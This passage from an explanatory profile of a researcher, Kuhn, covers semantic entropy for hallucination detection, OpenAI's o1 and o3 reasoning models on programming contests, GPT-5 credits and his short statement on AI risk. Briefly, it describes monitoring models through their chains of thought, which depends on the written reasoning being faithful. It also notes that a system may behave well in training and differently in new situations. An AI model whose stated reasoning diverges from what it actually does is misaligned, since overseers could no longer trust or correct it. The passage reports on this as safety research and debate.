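| Self-consistency, eight answers | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Both combined, two answers | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Agreement between answers, or self-consistency, did worse than asking the model how sure it was, given the same number of answers, except in law and on a small set of competition mathematics problems. In a separate comparison using one of the models, self-consistency was also much weaker with long reasoning than with short reasoning. But it clearly adds something, since combining self-consistency and stated confidence from two answers beat using either one from eight. For a reasoning model, getting two answers and asking about confidence looks like a better use of money than getting ten answers and computing semantic entropy.

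Researchers still use semantic entropy as a standard point of comparison. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a set of tests for hallucination detectors, includes it with the 2023 grouping rule almost unchanged. Newer methods often build on semantic entropy. For example, in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rephrase the question as well as resampling the answer, and group the answers in a more stable way. They report better results than strong existing methods on two question sets.

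The method remains useful where a wrong answer would have serious consequences, the answers are short and the model tends to make things up when it lacks the information. High semantic entropy is a good reason to distrust an answer, but a low value is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, especially with a large model.

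## What has he worked on at OpenAI, and what has he said about AI risk?

At OpenAI, Kuhn has worked on reasoning models, starting with o1 in 2024. He made his statement on AI risk earlier, while he was at Oxford.

### What was new about o1

A reasoning model such as o1 writes its intermediate steps in a chain of thought, where it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Earlier models could do some of this when users asked them to work step by step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do it well. In outline, the model attempts many problems, the training procedure scores the results, and the choices that led to good results become more likely.

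OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its announcement of 12 September 2024, that o1 got better with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. The second finding meant that a company could get better answers from a finished model by using more computation.

The announcement's main example is the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved about 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. People comparing answers strongly preferred an early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for tasks that needed reasoning, but not for some language tasks.

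OpenAI also presented o1 as an advance in safety. On a set of difficult harmful requests, GPT-4o responded safely 71% of the time and o1-preview 93%. The company hoped to monitor models by reading their chains of thought. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing, so OpenAI decided not to train the reasoning itself to comply with its policies. It showed users a summary instead of the raw text, partly for competitive reasons. Kuhn's own views on these arguments are unknown.

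### Kuhn's part in o1

OpenAI lists Kuhn as one of 47 "core contributors" to the reasoning research behind o1. It also lists leaders, 21 "foundational contributors" and a larger group of contributors. OpenAI doesn't define these ranks, but a core contributor presumably did more than somebody in the larger group. The names are in alphabetical order with no individual tasks, so it's unclear which part of the research Kuhn worked on.

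He is not in any of the separate safety lists, which cover safety research and infrastructure, tests for dangerous capabilities, and red teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave). Three other core contributors appear in both the safety lists and the other lists, so OpenAI did credit people twice when they had done both kinds of work. Kuhn's main work on o1 was therefore probably not on safety, though he may have made smaller contributions that the lists don't record.

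### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, February 2025) compares several OpenAI models on contest problems, which require writing a program that passes hidden tests within time and memory limits. Kuhn is one of 23 named authors, listed alphabetically by first name. The paper's credits list him among the six people who prepared data and the four who worked on the evaluation. They list other people for training the model that entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for high school students, and for its contest strategy.

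The question was whether people need to design a strategy for using a model in a contest, or whether a model can learn one in training. OpenAI built o1-ioi to test the first approach. Starting from o1, the team continued reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and then added a procedure for choosing which programs to submit:

1. **Generate.** The team split each problem into its separately scored subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each.
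2. **Group.** The model also wrote code to produce 256 random test inputs. Programs that gave the same output on every input went into the same group.
3. **Rank.** A trained scoring function rated the programs, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests.
4. **Submit.** The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, beginning with the hardest subtasks.

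Grouping programs by what they do resembles semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the procedure followed AlphaCode, an earlier contest-programming system, and Kuhn isn't among the people credited with it.

The other model was an early version of o3, trained with much more reinforcement learning and given no strategy designed for the contest. For each IOI problem, the team had the model write 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 that it had used the most computation to write.

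El-Kishky and colleagues also simulated 12 contests from Codeforces, a programming site. They chose contests held after the models' training data ended and checked for signs that the data included the problems. Each model could submit up to ten programs per problem. Human contestants earn more points for solving a problem sooner, but a model can attempt every problem at once. For each problem o3 solved, it therefore received the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts.

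The team turned the models' places in these contests into ratings, which work roughly as they do in chess. A contestant rated 400 points above another should finish ahead about ten times out of eleven.

| System | Codeforces rating | Better than | IOI 2024 score (out of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% | – |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62% | – |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% | – |
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 1,807 | 93% | 156 |
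| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 | 98% | 213 |
| o3, early versions | 2,724 | 99.8% | 395.64 |

The designed strategy helped o1-ioi. On Codeforces, rejecting programs that failed the public tests accounted for most of the gain, raising the rating to 2,092. o1-ioi also entered the IOI live, under the contestants' rules. The strategy added nearly 60 points over random submissions there, but the system finished around the middle of the field. When the team later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had evidently written many good programs that the strategy did not select.

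With 50 submissions, o3 beat that score. It had also learned to check its solutions to some problems by writing a second program, slower but easier to get right, and comparing the two programs' outputs before submitting the faster one. El-Kishky and colleagues concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning could replace strategies designed by hand.

The results support the narrower conclusion that a model with much more training can beat a weaker one that has a designed strategy. They don't show how o3 would have done with such a strategy, because the team didn't report testing that combination. o3 also had help choosing its submissions on Codeforces, where a trained scoring function ranked 1,162 programs for each problem. For one problem, only six programs were correct, so ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the first program submitted passed.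 In the IOI comparison, o3 attempted the problems after the contest was over, although its training data ended before the contest took place.

The paper also reports that o3, without any special strategy, scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing problems in real software. This is better evidence that the training was useful outside contests than another contest score would have been.

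### What models have done in contests since

In early 2025, o3 would have ranked among the top 200 active Codeforces contestants, still well behind the best human programmers, who have since lost that lead. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. A month later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main university contest, where the best human team solved 11. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the system had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", meaning no strategy designed for the contest. OpenAI did not train a special model for either event, which fits the 2025 paper's conclusion.

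In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), it solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. A year earlier, OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter the algorithm division.

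A strategy designed by people can still add a great deal, at least for a small model. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes GenCorrect, a procedure in which a model repeatedly writes, tests and improves programs. On the 2025 IOI problems, extra training raised a small model's score from 130 to 291, and GenCorrect raised it to 468, above the gold threshold. A larger system specialised for the contest scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 IOI under the same limits as the contestants. The human winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

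### GPT-5 and the system cards

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), published on 7 August, lists Kuhn as a contributor to GPT-5, one of the models in OpenAI's ICPC entry. This is his latest known model credit, nearly four months after the one for o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions with a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router chose between them. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), which covers the two open-weight models OpenAI released the same month, does not list Kuhn as a contributor.

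Some of the work on GPT-5 was close to Kuhn's Oxford research. OpenAI reported that, with web search on, responses from GPT-5's reasoning model were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those from the older o3 model. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Kuhn would have been an obvious person to work on this, but the contributor list doesn't give roles, so there is no evidence that he did.

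He is also an author of the o1 system card, and *ARES* (2025), a paper on reasoning models, lists him as one in its references. A system card is a document that a developer publishes about an AI system. It covers the system's intended use, test results and known weaknesses, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). Kuhn is very probably an author of the GPT-5 card too, because its author list, as cited in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026), closely follows the contributor list in the GPT-5 announcement.

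The cards report safety tests, but being listed as an author on one is weak evidence of having done safety work. The o1 card lists many people who, like Kuhn, are credited by OpenAI only for reasoning research.

### His statement on AI risk

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, lists Kuhn in its *AI Existential Safety Community*, a group of researchers interested in such risks from AI. His page there briefly explains why he cares about the subject. The page is undated, but it gives his affiliation as Oxford, and two of the three research interests it lists concern large language models. His papers turned to language models in 2022, so he probably wrote the explanation that year or later.

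His argument has four steps:

1. Highly capable AI systems may plausibly arrive in the near future.
2. AI could do a lot of good, but also significant harm if people develop it irresponsibly.
3. Even on fairly weak assumptions, future systems will probably be more powerful than humans in some ways.
4. If those systems are not sufficiently aligned with humans, meaning roughly that their aims don't match what people want, the results might be "dangerous and unpredictable".

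The third step is easy to accept because it doesn't require AI to surpass people at everything, and chess programs have been stronger than the best players for decades. But a superhuman chess program endangers nobody, so this step isn't enough to support the conclusion. The conclusion follows only if AI systems exceed humans in ways that matter for control, such as planning or persuasion, and there is some reason to think alignment could fail. Kuhn doesn't argue for either point, so his argument is best read as a reason to take the risk seriously, not as an estimate of its size.

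He gives no probability of disaster, no date beyond "the near future" and no view on what governments or companies should do. He doesn't mention human extinction, and the word "existential" appears only in the institute's questions. His answer is only four sentences long, so these omissions are weak evidence of what he thought. He also gave it before his known work at OpenAI, so it doesn't show what he thinks of the company's approach to safety or what he believes now.

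The institute also asked for research interests related to existential safety, and Kuhn listed uncertainty estimation in large language models, generalisation in deep learning, and scalable oversight. Both semantic entropy papers are about uncertainty estimation. His 2021 paper on prunability is about generalisation, although its experiments used image classifiers and had no direct connection to dangerous AI. Generalisation is usually linked to safety because a system may behave well in training and differently in a new situation.

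Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when their work is too extensive or too difficult for people to check unaided. Kuhn specified the automatic evaluation of language models, but none of the papers dblp lists for him is mainly about that. CLAM comes closest among his Oxford papers, because its tests used a simulated user. His evaluation work on programming contests is also related, but contest problems are an easy case for oversight because a program either passes the hidden tests or fails them. Oversight is difficult when nobody has a reliable test.
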